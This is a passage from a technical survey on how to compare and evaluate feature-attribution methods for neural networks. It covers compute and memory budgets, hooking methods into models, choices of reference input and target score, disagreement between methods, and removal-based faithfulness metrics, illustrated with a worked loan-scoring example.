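Attribution patching is a cheap estimate of activation patching. Instead of running the model again with a saved activation a′ in place of the original a, it uses the gradient to estimate how much the target score M would change:

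$$M(a') - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a)$$

Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are, because the backward pass gives the gradient for every component at once (*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, 2023).

Attribution patching can give poor estimates because it treats the rest of the network as linear. Zhang and Wang's *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compared it with exact patching on Llama 3.1 8B. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 20% of the range of true effects on a task about names and 53% on factual recall. In GPT-2, the estimate ranked one attention head 27th although its true effect was the seventh largest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error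 on GPT-2. A sensible compromise is to estimate every component and then patch a short list exactly. The list should include components whose estimates look unreliable, or it will miss heads like the one ranked 27th.

The amount of computation an SAE adds depends on the size of its dictionary. Each activation in Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers. The encoder of the 16,000-feature dictionary that McDougall and colleagues released has about 88 million weights, which adds roughly 0.3% to the computation of a forward pass. With a million features, the encoder has 5.6 billion weights and adds about 21%. The forward pass can stop at the layer the SAE reads, so reading a middle layer takes only about half a pass.

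### Running time and memory

Pass counts predict running times only roughly. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured the average time per explanation on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 |
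| ReAGent, which replaces words with suggestions from another language model | 17.5 |
| Value zeroing, which blanks out one token's contribution at a time | 45.2 |

Processing 500 inputs would take about five minutes with gradient times input and more than six hours with value zeroing. Integrated gradients made 16 times as many passes as gradient times input but took only about 10 times as long, probably because Huang and Chan processed eight steps in one batch, which uses a GPU more efficiently.

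Not every variant of integrated gradients can run its steps in batches. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that guided integrated gradients must run its steps one after another, because it chooses each step from the result of the last. Another variant, which blurs the image instead of fading it to black, can use batches, but the blurring makes each step take about six times as long.

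Timings are comparable only if the evaluator measures them the same way. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes a good procedure. The timing excludes loading the model and data, starts after a warm-up image and stops only once the GPU has finished. Each perturbation method uses the largest batch that its code and the available memory allow, and the result is an average over 100 images. This measures throughput, which is the right measure for comparing methods on hundreds of inputs. For someone who needs a single explanation quickly, the time for a batch of one is more useful.

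A model stored at 16 bits takes two bytes per weight, or 16 GB for 8 billion weights. Methods that use only forward passes need little more memory, because the program can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. For a backward pass, the program has to keep those activations. With gradient checkpointing, it keeps only some of them and recomputes the rest. *A Practical Survey on Faster and Lighter Transformers* (2021) cites an implementation that reportedly uses a tenth of the memory but takes 20% more time.

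Some programs also store unnecessary gradients. Explaining an input requires gradients only for the input's embeddings, but PyTorch also computes them for the model's weights by default. Switching those off saves several gigabytes. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) scored the model's weights, so it had to store a gradient for each one. It measured a peak of 13.8 GB on a model with 3 billion weights, which take up only about 6 GB themselves.

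*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), a framework for testing attributions against random ones, left out integrated gradients for models with 7 billion or more parameters because of memory. But it included plain gradients for the same models, and integrated gradients needs hardly more memory if it takes one step at a time. Huang and Chan ran it on an 8-billion-parameter model with a 48 GB GPU. So an evaluator who runs out of memory should reduce the batch size before dropping the method. Smaller batches help less with large dictionaries, because the weights alone take up so much memory. The million-feature encoder for Gemma 3 27B takes about 11 GB at 16 bits, in addition to the model's 54 GB.

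### Connecting a method to a model

Getting a method to work with a particular model can take longer than running it. Most methods for internal components attach code, called a hook, to specific parts of the model. To attach a hook, a researcher needs the name of the right part, and these names vary between models. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, from which most researchers load open models, the layers of GPT-2 are at `model.transformer.h` and those of Llama are at `model.model.layers`.

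Library updates can break hooks without causing an error. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that version 4.54 of Transformers changed what Llama and Qwen layers return, from a tuple (a list of items) to a single array of activations. Code that took the first item of the tuple would now take the first example in the batch. The program could keep running and produce wrong results, as happened in many interpretability experiments. Like interp-engine, the nnterp library uses the same names for every supported model. Whenever it loads a model, it also runs a few tests, such as checking that activations have the expected shape and that changing one affects the output.

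TransformerLens used to avoid the naming problem by reimplementing each model in its own code. Its migration guide now describes any difference between the reimplementation and the original as a latent source of bugs. The conversion also took extra memory, which *TDHook* (2025) found to scale badly with model size. Version 3 instead wraps the original Hugging Face model and adds uniform hook points. It supported 48 architectures at release, according to TransformerLens.

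Some attribution methods need a separate rule for each type of layer. The best known is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the output score, dividing each neuron's share of the score, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 6 and 2 to a neuron with a relevance of 4, they receive 3 and 1. This works for linear layers, but attention and normalisation layers need their own rules.

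According to *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025), LXT, the main LRP toolkit for transformers, supports a short list of model families, and each requires its own modified copy of the model's code. Lee and Millan Arias wrote rules for 47 basic operations that programmers use to build model layers, such as addition and matrix multiplication. The rules covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 varied architectures. Even addition was difficult to handle, because PyTorch doesn't store the two numbers being added. The gradient doesn't depend on them, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance, so the program has to recover them from elsewhere in the computation.

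In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved that a modified version of gradient times input gives the same result as LRP. This makes LRP simpler to implement, because PyTorch's ordinary backward pass can do most of the computation. They also adapted a related method, ALTI-Logit, to Llama's attention and normalisation layers. They didn't adapt it to BERT, which would have required a substantial redesign. An evaluator who wants to include such a method should look for an existing version for the chosen model before planning to write one.

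Fused attention code runs fast by combining several operations into one, but it never stores the full table of attention weights, so a hook can't read them. The usual solution is to switch to the "eager" version, which stores the table but makes the forward pass slower. TransformerLens forces the eager version for some models, as documented in *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*.

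Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits so that a large model fits on a smaller GPU. Huang and Chan ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama at 4 bits on one 80 GB GPU. At 16 bits, the weights alone would take 140 GB. Gradient methods need a backward pass, which some quantised formats have lacked. The Transformers library added one for the 8-bit format FP8, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes*.

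Quantisation also changes the model being explained. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found that it had little effect on the faithfulness of self-explanations, though it did more damage in smaller models. That result doesn't cover attributions or circuits. If the deployed model is quantised, an auditor should explain that version. Otherwise, the evaluator should compare a few explanations from the quantised and full-precision versions of a smaller model in the same family.

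In **mixture-of-experts models**, a router sends each token to a few of many "expert" blocks. Hugging Face's *Experts backends* describes several interchangeable ways to compute the experts, including a plain reference version and faster ones. Many models store all of a layer's experts in one three-dimensional array, but many tools expect a separate linear layer for each expert. vLLM's *Adding MoE Support* explains that its compression tool splits the array for this reason. Interpretability tools that attach hooks to linear layers have the same problem.

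Routing also complicates the explanations. A gradient measures the effect of a small change with the same experts active, so it cannot predict what happens when removing a word sends the remaining tokens to other experts. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) argues that attribution methods designed for ordinary models miss these interactions. A first comparison is easier to interpret on a model without experts.

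**Tokenisers.** Models split the same text into different tokens, which can rule out a task. One of Zhang and Wang's tasks patches a two-digit number that has to be a single token, but Gemma's tokeniser splits "42" into two, so they couldn't run some of their methods on it. Tokenisation also affects how much compute a method needs. Basu and Chakraborty report that GPT-2 uses 8.1 times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English, so occluding one token at a time takes about eight times as many passes for a text of the same length. Working with whole words avoids most of this, and *Interpreto* (2025), a library with 10 attribution methods, lets the user choose the unit.

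### A worked budget

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare six methods on 500 inputs of 100 tokens each, with the settings from the first table.

| Item | Forward passes per input | Total for 500 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 | 500 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 1,500 |
| Occlusion | 101 | 50,500 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 150 | 75,000 |
| LIME, 1,000 variants | 1,000 | 500,000 |
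| SHAP, 2,000 samples | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All explanations | 3,255 | 1,627,500 |
| Scoring | 112 | 56,000 |

To score an explanation, the evaluator removes features from the input and runs the model again. This budget uses two *removal operators*, or rules for taking features out, such as deleting words and replacing them with others. Each input has 56 selections of words to score under each operator, including 50 *random controls*, which are randomly chosen selections that show the score expected by chance. Scoring 500 inputs therefore takes 500 × 2 × 56 = 56,000 model runs.

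All six methods can share the controls as long as every explanation selects the same number of words. With separate controls for each method, scoring would take 306,000 passes. Either way, producing the explanations takes far more compute than scoring them, and SHAP alone accounts for about 60% of the total compute.

In Basu and Chakraborty's experiments, each combination of model and dataset took about 15 minutes on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, using 500 inputs and 50 random controls. Each combination needed at least 25,000 passes, or about 28 a second. At this speed, scoring would take 34 minutes, SHAP 10 hours and all the explanations together about 16 hours. Longer inputs, a larger model or repeating LIME and SHAP with several random seeds would take more time.

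Reducing the number of features helps more than a faster GPU. If the evaluator groups the 100 tokens into 10 phrases, occlusion needs 11 passes and exact Shapley values need 1,024, about half as many as the SHAP estimate. The evaluator then has to score the other methods on phrases too.

### Equal compute or the authors' settings

This budget gives SHAP 2,000 passes per input and gradient times input the equivalent of three. If SHAP scores higher, it could be because the method is better or because it used more compute. Comparing methods at equal compute rules out the second explanation. The differences in compute can be large. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared methods that used a fixed number of steps, such as 200, with one that chooses its own number and averaged 2,040.

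But giving every method the same amount of compute can handicap one designed to use more. Huang and Chan kept the default settings for most methods but reduced ReAGent's search because the full version was too slow. ReAGent then came last among the non-random methods on three of the four average scores (two metrics on each of two models). These results are fair evidence of how ReAGent performs with a reduced search, but not of how well the full version would have done.

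Equal compute is also hard to define. Zhang and Wang count backward passes, and their correction to attribution patching needs twice as many as the uncorrected version, but in a timing test it took 2.8 times as long. Gradient times input has no setting that would let it use more compute. More compute can also make a result worse. On one task with the small model Pythia-410M, the single-step correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, while a five-step version lowered it to 18%.

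It is best to run each adjustable method with several numbers of passes, such as 50, 200, 1,000 and 2,000, and plot its score against the measured time. The plot should mark the setting recommended in the method's paper, and methods with a fixed number of passes appear as single points. If there is only time to test one setting, the choice should depend on the intended use. An auditor with ten disputed loan decisions has time to use the recommended settings, whereas a company that wants to explain every decision needs to know which method is best within a fraction of a second.

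### A pilot before the full run

A pilot on about 20 inputs reveals most of these problems at 4% of the cost. It should include the longest inputs, since memory use grows with length, and some with numbers, unusual characters or other languages if the full set has them. Twenty inputs are enough to estimate the average cost but too few to rank methods. Each method should pass four checks:

| Question | Check | Go | No-go, and what to try |
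|---|---|---|---|
| Does it run? | Look for errors, missing values and features without a score | Every input gets a complete explanation | Fix the hooks or the tokenisation, or use another library |
| Does it fit in memory? | Record peak memory on the longest inputs | About 10% of the memory stays free | Use smaller batches, checkpointing or a smaller model |
| Does it give the same answer twice? | Repeat with the same seed, then with a new one | The same seed gives the same numbers up to rounding, and a new seed gives mostly the same top features | Look for a bug if the same seed disagrees; use more samples if only the new seed does |
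| Will it finish within budget? | Multiply the average time by 500 and by the number of repeats | The total fits the time available | Use fewer features, samples or inputs |

If the evaluator runs one method on fewer inputs, the others should be scored on the same smaller set. If a method still fails, the evaluator should report that it was excluded and why. The evaluator should also leave the pilot inputs out of the final scores, since the settings were chosen to work on them.

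## Putting every method to the same question

Methods that pass the pilot can still give different attributions for the same output. Often they simply measure different things, and then neither result is an error. A model small enough to work out by hand shows how this happens:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 0.6\,(x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$$

Suppose that f scores loan applications. Each input is 1 if the applicant has a salary (x₁), a guarantor (x₂) or a clean repayment record (x₃), and 0 otherwise. The part in brackets equals 1 for anyone with a salary, a guarantor or both. Either one is therefore worth 0.6, and having both adds nothing. An applicant with all three scores 1, and an applicant with none scores 0. For the applicant with all three, the methods give:

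| Method | Reference input | Salary | Guarantor | Clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | None | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Occlusion | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

This applicant still scores 1 without the salary, because the guarantor is enough, so occlusion gives the salary 0. It also gives the guarantor 0, because the salary is enough. The gradient for the salary is 0.6(1 − x₂), which is zero for anyone with a guarantor. These zeros are accurate, since losing either one alone would not change the applicant's score. They would mislead only someone who took them to mean that the model ignores salaries.

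Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the whole rise from 0 to 1 among the inputs. In the Shapley calculation, the salary raises the score by 0.6 if it is added before the guarantor and by nothing if it is added afterwards, which averages 0.3. In integrated gradients, the salary's gradient falls steadily from 0.6 to 0 along the line, which also averages 0.3. This is a reasonable share of the total but a poor prediction of what happens when the salary is removed, because the score stays at 1 instead of dropping to 0.7.

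The reference (0, 1, 0) is someone who has only a guarantor and scores 0.6. The score now rises by just 0.4, all from the repayment record. The guarantor gets no credit because it is the same in both cases, and the salary gets none because the guarantor already makes it redundant.

LIME can produce either answer, depending on how it weights the feature combinations. If it replaces removed features with zeros and weights all eight combinations equally, its linear fit is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). If nearly all the weight goes to the original input and the three variants with one feature missing, the fit approaches (0, 0, 0.4). The weighting therefore affects both what LIME measures and how precisely it measures it.

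Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a reference, a path, a rule for absent features and a way of perturbing the input. Taken literally, this would rule out most comparisons, because the path is part of what makes integrated gradients a distinct method. A more practical rule is to fix the target score, the reference input, the unit and the treatment of signs, and let the methods differ in the rest. Occlusion and Shapley values will still measure different quantities, so the evaluator also has to decide which one the user needs. Occlusion suits an applicant who is about to lose a guarantor and needs to know the effect of that single change. Shapley values suit a bank that wants to know how much each feature contributed to the score.

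### The target score

For a classifier, the target score is usually a logit or a probability, and the choice can reverse an attribution's sign. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a feature can raise a class's logit and still lower its probability, and calls such a feature a *weak positive contributor*.

This is possible because a class's probability depends on all the logits. The softmax function turns the logits o into probabilities:

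$$p_y = \frac{e^{o_y}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

Suppose that adding a feature raises the logit of class y by ξ_y and the logit of each other class k by ξ_k. The term for y grows by a factor of exp(ξ_y). The terms for the other classes together grow by a weighted average of exp(ξ_k), where each class's weight is its share of the probability that y does not have. If that average is larger than exp(ξ_y), y loses ground. A feature is therefore a weak positive contributor when

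$$1 < e^{\xi_y} < \sum_{k \neq y} \frac{p_k}{1 - p_y}\, e^{\xi_k}$$

where the probabilities are those without the feature.

For example, suppose a classifier is shown a photograph of a wolf with its ears hidden. The logits are 2 for "wolf" and 1 for "husky", so the probability of "wolf" is 73%. Revealing the pointed ears adds 1 to the wolf logit and 2 to the husky logit. Both logits are now 3, and the probability of "wolf" drops to 50%. Occlusion gives the ears a score of +1 if the target is the wolf logit and −0.23 if it is the probability, and both scores are correct.

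The proof assumes that the evaluator can remove a feature perfectly, and it compares the full input with the input lacking that one feature. It therefore applies most directly to occlusion. Shapley values average many such comparisons, so a reversal in one of them may not appear in the average.

When there is one obvious rival class, the difference between the two logits is a good target. In the example, it falls from 1 to 0 as the probability falls too. With only two classes, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of this difference, so gradient times input ranks the features in the same order for both targets. At a probability of 99%, however, this factor is only about 0.01, which makes the attributions for the probability tiny. Integrated gradients can rank the features differently for the two targets because p changes along its path.

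A model's explanation of its own answer doesn't correspond to any of these numbers. The evaluator can compare the words cited in the explanation with the top words of an attribution, but can't compare the sizes of the scores.

### The reference input

To give integrated gradients the same reference as SHAP, the evaluator can run it from each row of SHAP's background data and average the results, a variant known as expected gradients. Occlusion can fill in values from the same rows. Gradient times input has no reference, but the evaluator can add a reference x′ by multiplying the gradient by x − x′ instead of x.

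The reference can change the sign of the scores as well as their size. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which switching from an all-zero reference to an average input could reverse the sign of integrated gradients for most features. In photographs, zero usually means black. Since integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the pixel and its reference value, a black pixel then scores zero even if the model relies on it to identify a black cat. They recommend a blurred or average image instead. No reference suits every purpose, so it is worth repeating the comparison with a second one to see whether the same method still ranks first.

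Even with the same reference data, two versions of SHAP can treat absent features differently. The usual version fills them in without regard to the remaining features, which can create combinations that never occur. A *conditional* version fills them in with values that are typical given the remaining features. Suppose that a model uses only the salary, and that in the data the people with a salary are exactly those with a guarantor. The usual version gives the guarantor no credit, while the conditional version splits the credit equally between the two features because knowing about the guarantor reveals the salary. The usual version is the better choice here for finding out what the model uses.

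### Units, signs and pooling

Scores for pixels, patches, tokens and words are not comparable until the evaluator converts them to a common unit. For text, whole words are the most convenient. With integrated gradients, the evaluator can add up the scores of a word's tokens. Adding up token scores also works as an approximation for Shapley values, although a calculation with words as the players may divide the total somewhat differently. Occlusion scores can't be added this way, so occlusion has to be run again on whole words. In the loan model, removing either the salary or the guarantor alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 0.6.

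Pooling token scores into word scores differently can change how the words rank. For example, suppose one word has three tokens that score 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, and another has a single token that scores 0.3. Adding the scores gives the three-token word 0.2 and ranks it second, while adding their absolute values gives it 1.0 and ranks it first. Summing absolute values also tends to favour words that the tokeniser splits into many tokens.

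Ranking features by signed score finds those that support the target, while ranking by absolute score finds those that matter in either direction. Every method in a comparison should be ranked the same way. Attention weights are never negative, so a comparison that includes them has to use absolute scores for every method. Gradient scores can be signed, like the dot product of a token's gradient and its embedding, or unsigned, like the length of the gradient vector. Cai and colleagues blame a disputed finding about retraining-based evaluation on mixing signed and unsigned variants of integrated gradients.

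Opposite effects can also cancel out. Cai and colleagues give the example f = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1), where integrated gradients from (0, 0) assigns zero to both features. They say this underestimates two influential features, but the output is 0 at both points, so there is no change to divide between the features. The Shapley values are zero for the same reason. Occlusion gives −1 to each feature, because removing either one raises the output to 1. Integrated gradients and Shapley values alone are therefore not enough to tell which features the model uses.

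### Explanations of different forms

All the attributions in the loan example rank the clean record first. Yet removing the salary and the guarantor together lowers the score by 0.6, while removing the record and either one of them lowers it by only 0.4. If the bank approves everyone who scores at least 0.5, removing the salary and the guarantor is the smallest change that leads to a refusal. A *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change that would alter the decision, would therefore consist of the two features that the attributions rank lowest.

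*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) found a similar mismatch when language models judged whether two records described the same thing. For ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama 3.1, the features the model rated as important overlapped little with those changed in its counterfactuals. The overlap was greater for Claude 4.6. As the loan model shows, low overlap doesn't by itself make either explanation unfaithful.

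Explanations can also differ in size. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares three types of explanation on tasks in which a model reads two texts, such as a claim and the evidence for it. The types are single tokens, pairs of tokens with one from each text, and pairs of spans (runs of consecutive tokens). The top-ranked item covers one token for the first type, two for the second, and usually more than two for the third. If an evaluator removed only the top item from each ranking, the span method would have an advantage just from removing more text.

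Their solution is to count the distinct tokens in the top k span pairs for each input:

$$\theta_{x,k} = |T_{\text{span}}(x, k)|$$

Here T is the set of those tokens. The evaluator then works down the lists of single tokens and token pairs until the items taken from each list also cover θ tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun's thesis, which includes this work, gives an example that pairs the phrase "Rodney King riots" in a claim with the same phrase in the evidence. If each word is one token, this span pair covers six tokens. The matching explanations are the top six single tokens and the top three token pairs, or more pairs if some share a token. A pair can add two tokens, so the count may jump from five to seven. The evaluator needs a rule for that case, such as leaving out one token of the last pair.

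Sun and colleagues tested two small language models on two datasets with three attribution techniques, for 12 comparisons. When they removed the selected tokens, single tokens changed the prediction most often in seven comparisons and token pairs in five. When they kept only the selected tokens, span pairs preserved the prediction best in seven comparisons and single tokens in three. They attribute this to spans including context words that keep the text meaningful but contribute little to the prediction. On the fact-checking data, however, pairs and spans did little or no better than random tokens in this second test, so the success of spans there is not very impressive.

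Matching the number of tokens makes the sizes fair, but it treats a pair as two separate tokens and ignores the claim that they interact. Testing that claim takes four runs of the model. For the salary and the guarantor:

$$f(1,1,1) - f(0,1,1) - f(1,0,1) + f(0,0,1) = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0.4 = -0.6$$

A result of zero would mean that the two effects are additive. Here the result is negative because each feature can substitute for the other.

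### Fair tuning and fair scoring

Most methods have settings, such as LIME's weighting or the layer from which to take attention weights. An evaluator who tries 20 settings for one method and only the default for the others will favour the tuned method even if the settings make no difference. If the scores of 20 equally good settings have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest score will be about 0.019 too high. Every method should get the same number of trials or the same amount of compute for tuning.

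The evaluator should choose the settings on a separate validation split and then score each method once on the test inputs. For 500 test inputs, another 100 for validation would be reasonable, and these can include the 20 from the pilot. If the evaluator developed one of the methods, somebody else should keep the test set hidden until the settings are final. The evaluator should use the same target score, reference input, unit and treatment of signs for every method. Switching the loan model's reference to (0, 1, 0) might improve a method's score, but only because the method would then measure something else.

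Careful tuning does not help if the scoring rule favours one method by construction. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values automatically pass a test of whether attributions add up, so that test can't be used to tell which is better. *Infidelity* is the average squared error when attributions are used to predict the effects of random perturbations. Sarpong and Commey give a formula for the attribution that minimises it, which is a least-squares fit much like LIME's. A method that used this formula with the same perturbations would automatically get the best score. Cai and colleagues cite work by Wang and Wang that searches directly for the order of removal that changes a prediction most. That order gets an excellent removal score, even though the search isn't meant to describe how the model works.

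In related evidence from Sun's thesis, models trained to improve on one measure of the faithfulness of their written reasoning often did not improve on others. A method's success on the measure it optimises is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness in general.

A test can also favor some methods in less obvious ways. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) shifted each feature by the same amount and checked whether the features with larger attributions changed the output more. In the earlier example of 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, SHAP correctly gave the features 3 and 4, but equal shifts change the output in the ratio 3 to 2, so a correct SHAP explanation would fail this test. LIME matched the measured effects better than SHAP, with average rank correlations of 0.71 against 0.63 on house prices and 0.31 against 0.29 on wine quality. Some of that lead may be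 because the test suits methods that estimate slopes.

Cai and colleagues' own experiments raise a similar problem. They replaced removed pixels with the reference value that integrated gradients uses. On their three small datasets, integrated gradients then beat two methods that have no reference, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to its reference, so a different replacement would bias the evaluation. That is a fair defence of integrated gradients, but it doesn't show how the three methods would compare with another replacement. Even with the matching replacement, integrated gradients did no better than random on Swin-T, an image transformer. A comparison should use at least two removal operators, including one that none of the methods uses itself.

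### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, gave the problem its name. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all of them thought that the raw values from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures and applied them to six methods. Some of the rank correlations were:

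| Data | Methods compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Images, divided into patches | LIME and SHAP | 0.90 |
| Images, pixel by pixel | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | 0.001 |
| News text | LIME and the other methods | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News text | SHAP and the other methods | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Sarpong and Commey summarize this work as a median below 0.5, which hides a very wide range. The two image results come from different pairs of methods, so the greater agreement with larger units may be due to the methods rather than the size of the units.

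Some of the other measures are hard to interpret without a chance level. On data about criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average, so a high overlap is unremarkable. On news text, they compared the top 11 of about 44 words, where chance gives 25%. Their *rank agreement* is much stricter because it counts only features in exactly the same position. The orders A, B, C, D and B, C, D, A contain the same features but have a rank agreement of zero. Most values for text were below 0.1, but a low value on such a strict measure doesn't necessarily mean that the methods chose different features.

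On tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two measure contributions. For 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 at (0.1, 1), the gradient ranks x₁ first, with 3 against −2, but gradient times input ranks x₂ first, with −2 against 0.3. At least part of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing different quantities. Sampling noise is a less likely cause, since Krishna and colleagues used either enough samples for the explanations to settle or far more than earlier work recommended. In a follow-up survey on how practitioners resolve such disagreements, 86% of responses were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission that they didn't know what to do.

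Later researchers tried to reduce the disagreement. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) proposed that methods agree more about phrases than about single tokens, and criticised fixed top-k cut-offs as partly arbitrary. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) explored segment-by-segment explanations for summarisation models. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trained the model so that its explanations would agree. This can't be done when the model is frozen, and agreement produced by such training would be poor evidence that the explanations are right.

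Changing the model can produce as much disagreement as changing the method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) kept the method fixed and compared pairs of models that made the same predictions. In 35% of the pairs, the rank correlation between the two models' explanations was below 0.5. The share was above 60% on a text dataset with 856 features and below 20% on a dataset with four. Methods tested on different models may therefore disagree because of the models.

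Agreement can be misleading too. On the wine data, Spieker and colleagues found that LIME ranked the same feature first for all 27 of the most accurate models, while SHAP's top feature differed in about 12% of model pairs. They could not tell whether one feature really dominated or LIME was hiding differences between the models.

When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking the target score and the unit, then the reference and the rule for absent features, and then whether more samples change the result. They would report a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks. Even then, neither method has to be wrong. In the loan model, occlusion and Shapley values use the same target, unit and reference, and both are exact, but they still disagree about the salary.

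## Scoring explanations by changing the input

An evaluator can choose between explanations that disagree by changing the input, running the frozen model again and checking whether the output changes as each explanation implies. Many metrics quantify this check, and some of the best known for feature attributions are sufficiency, comprehensiveness, removal curves and infidelity. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) sorted the automatic metrics from 362 publications on explanations of all kinds into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

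### Keeping or removing the top features

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers, proposed two scores for a *rationale*, a subset of the input named as the important part. An attribution can be turned into a rationale by taking its top k features. Let s be the target score, R the rationale, x^R the input with only the rationale kept, and x^{∖R} the input with the rationale removed:

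$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the named features lowers the output. For sufficiency, a low value is good because it means that those features alone preserve the output.

In the loan model, where removing a feature sets it to 0, the applicant with all three features scores 1. The two scores can then be worked out by hand:

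| Rationale | Output with only the rationale | Sufficiency (low is good) | Output without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean record | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Salary and clean record | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Salary and guarantor | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The salary scores better than the clean record on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. The two metrics also rank the pairs differently. These numbers contain no noise, so more data would not help. The rankings differ because the guarantor can substitute for the salary. A rationale needs only one of the two to score well on sufficiency, and including the other wastes a place. It has to include both to score well on comprehensiveness, because the output doesn't change until both are removed.

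Either score can be negative, which means the model became more confident after losing part of its input. Both scores also depend on the size of the rationale. A rationale that contains the entire input has a perfect sufficiency of 0, so only rationales of equal size are comparable. To avoid relying on a single size, DeYoung and colleagues averaged each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

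### Removal curves

Averaging over sizes goes back to work on images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, removed regions of a picture one after another, starting with the one that a heat map ranked highest. If x^(k) is the picture after k removals, their score is the average drop over L steps:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[s(x^{(0)}) - s(x^{(k)})\bigr]$$

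AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a high value is good. In their experiments, they overwrote square regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values and stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the picture.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) measures the area under the same kind of curve and calls it *deletion*, so a low value is good. It adds an opposite test, *insertion*, which starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores the pixels in order of importance. The output should rise quickly, so a large area is good.

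These two tests can also disagree. If the loan features are removed in the order record, salary, guarantor, the outputs are 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, an average drop of 0.45. The order salary, record, guarantor gives 1, 1, 0.6 and 0, an average drop of 0.35, so starting with the record scores better on deletion. Restoring the features from nothing in the first order gives 0, 0.4, 1 and 1, an average of 0.6. The second order gives 0, 0.6, 1 and 1, an average of 0.65, so starting with the salary scores better on insertion.

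*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that, on images, sharp heat maps score better on deletion and spread-out ones score better on insertion. The paper recommends deletion because the first few removals leave a picture close to the original, whereas insertion starts from an artificial one. The argument is reasonable, but the paper's own method also did best on deletion, while the method from *RISE* did best on insertion.

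An evaluator can also remove the least important features first, in which case a good ranking keeps the output high for as long as possible. Li and colleagues combine both directions in M4 by taking the area between the two curves:

$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[s(x^{(k)}_{\text{least first}}) - s(x^{(k)}_{\text{most first}})\bigr]$$

### Infidelity

Rationales and removal curves use only the order of the features and ignore the sizes of the attributions. Infidelity, the average squared error mentioned earlier, tests the sizes. For an attribution φ and a random change I to the input, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as:

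$$\text{INFD}(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\varphi - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

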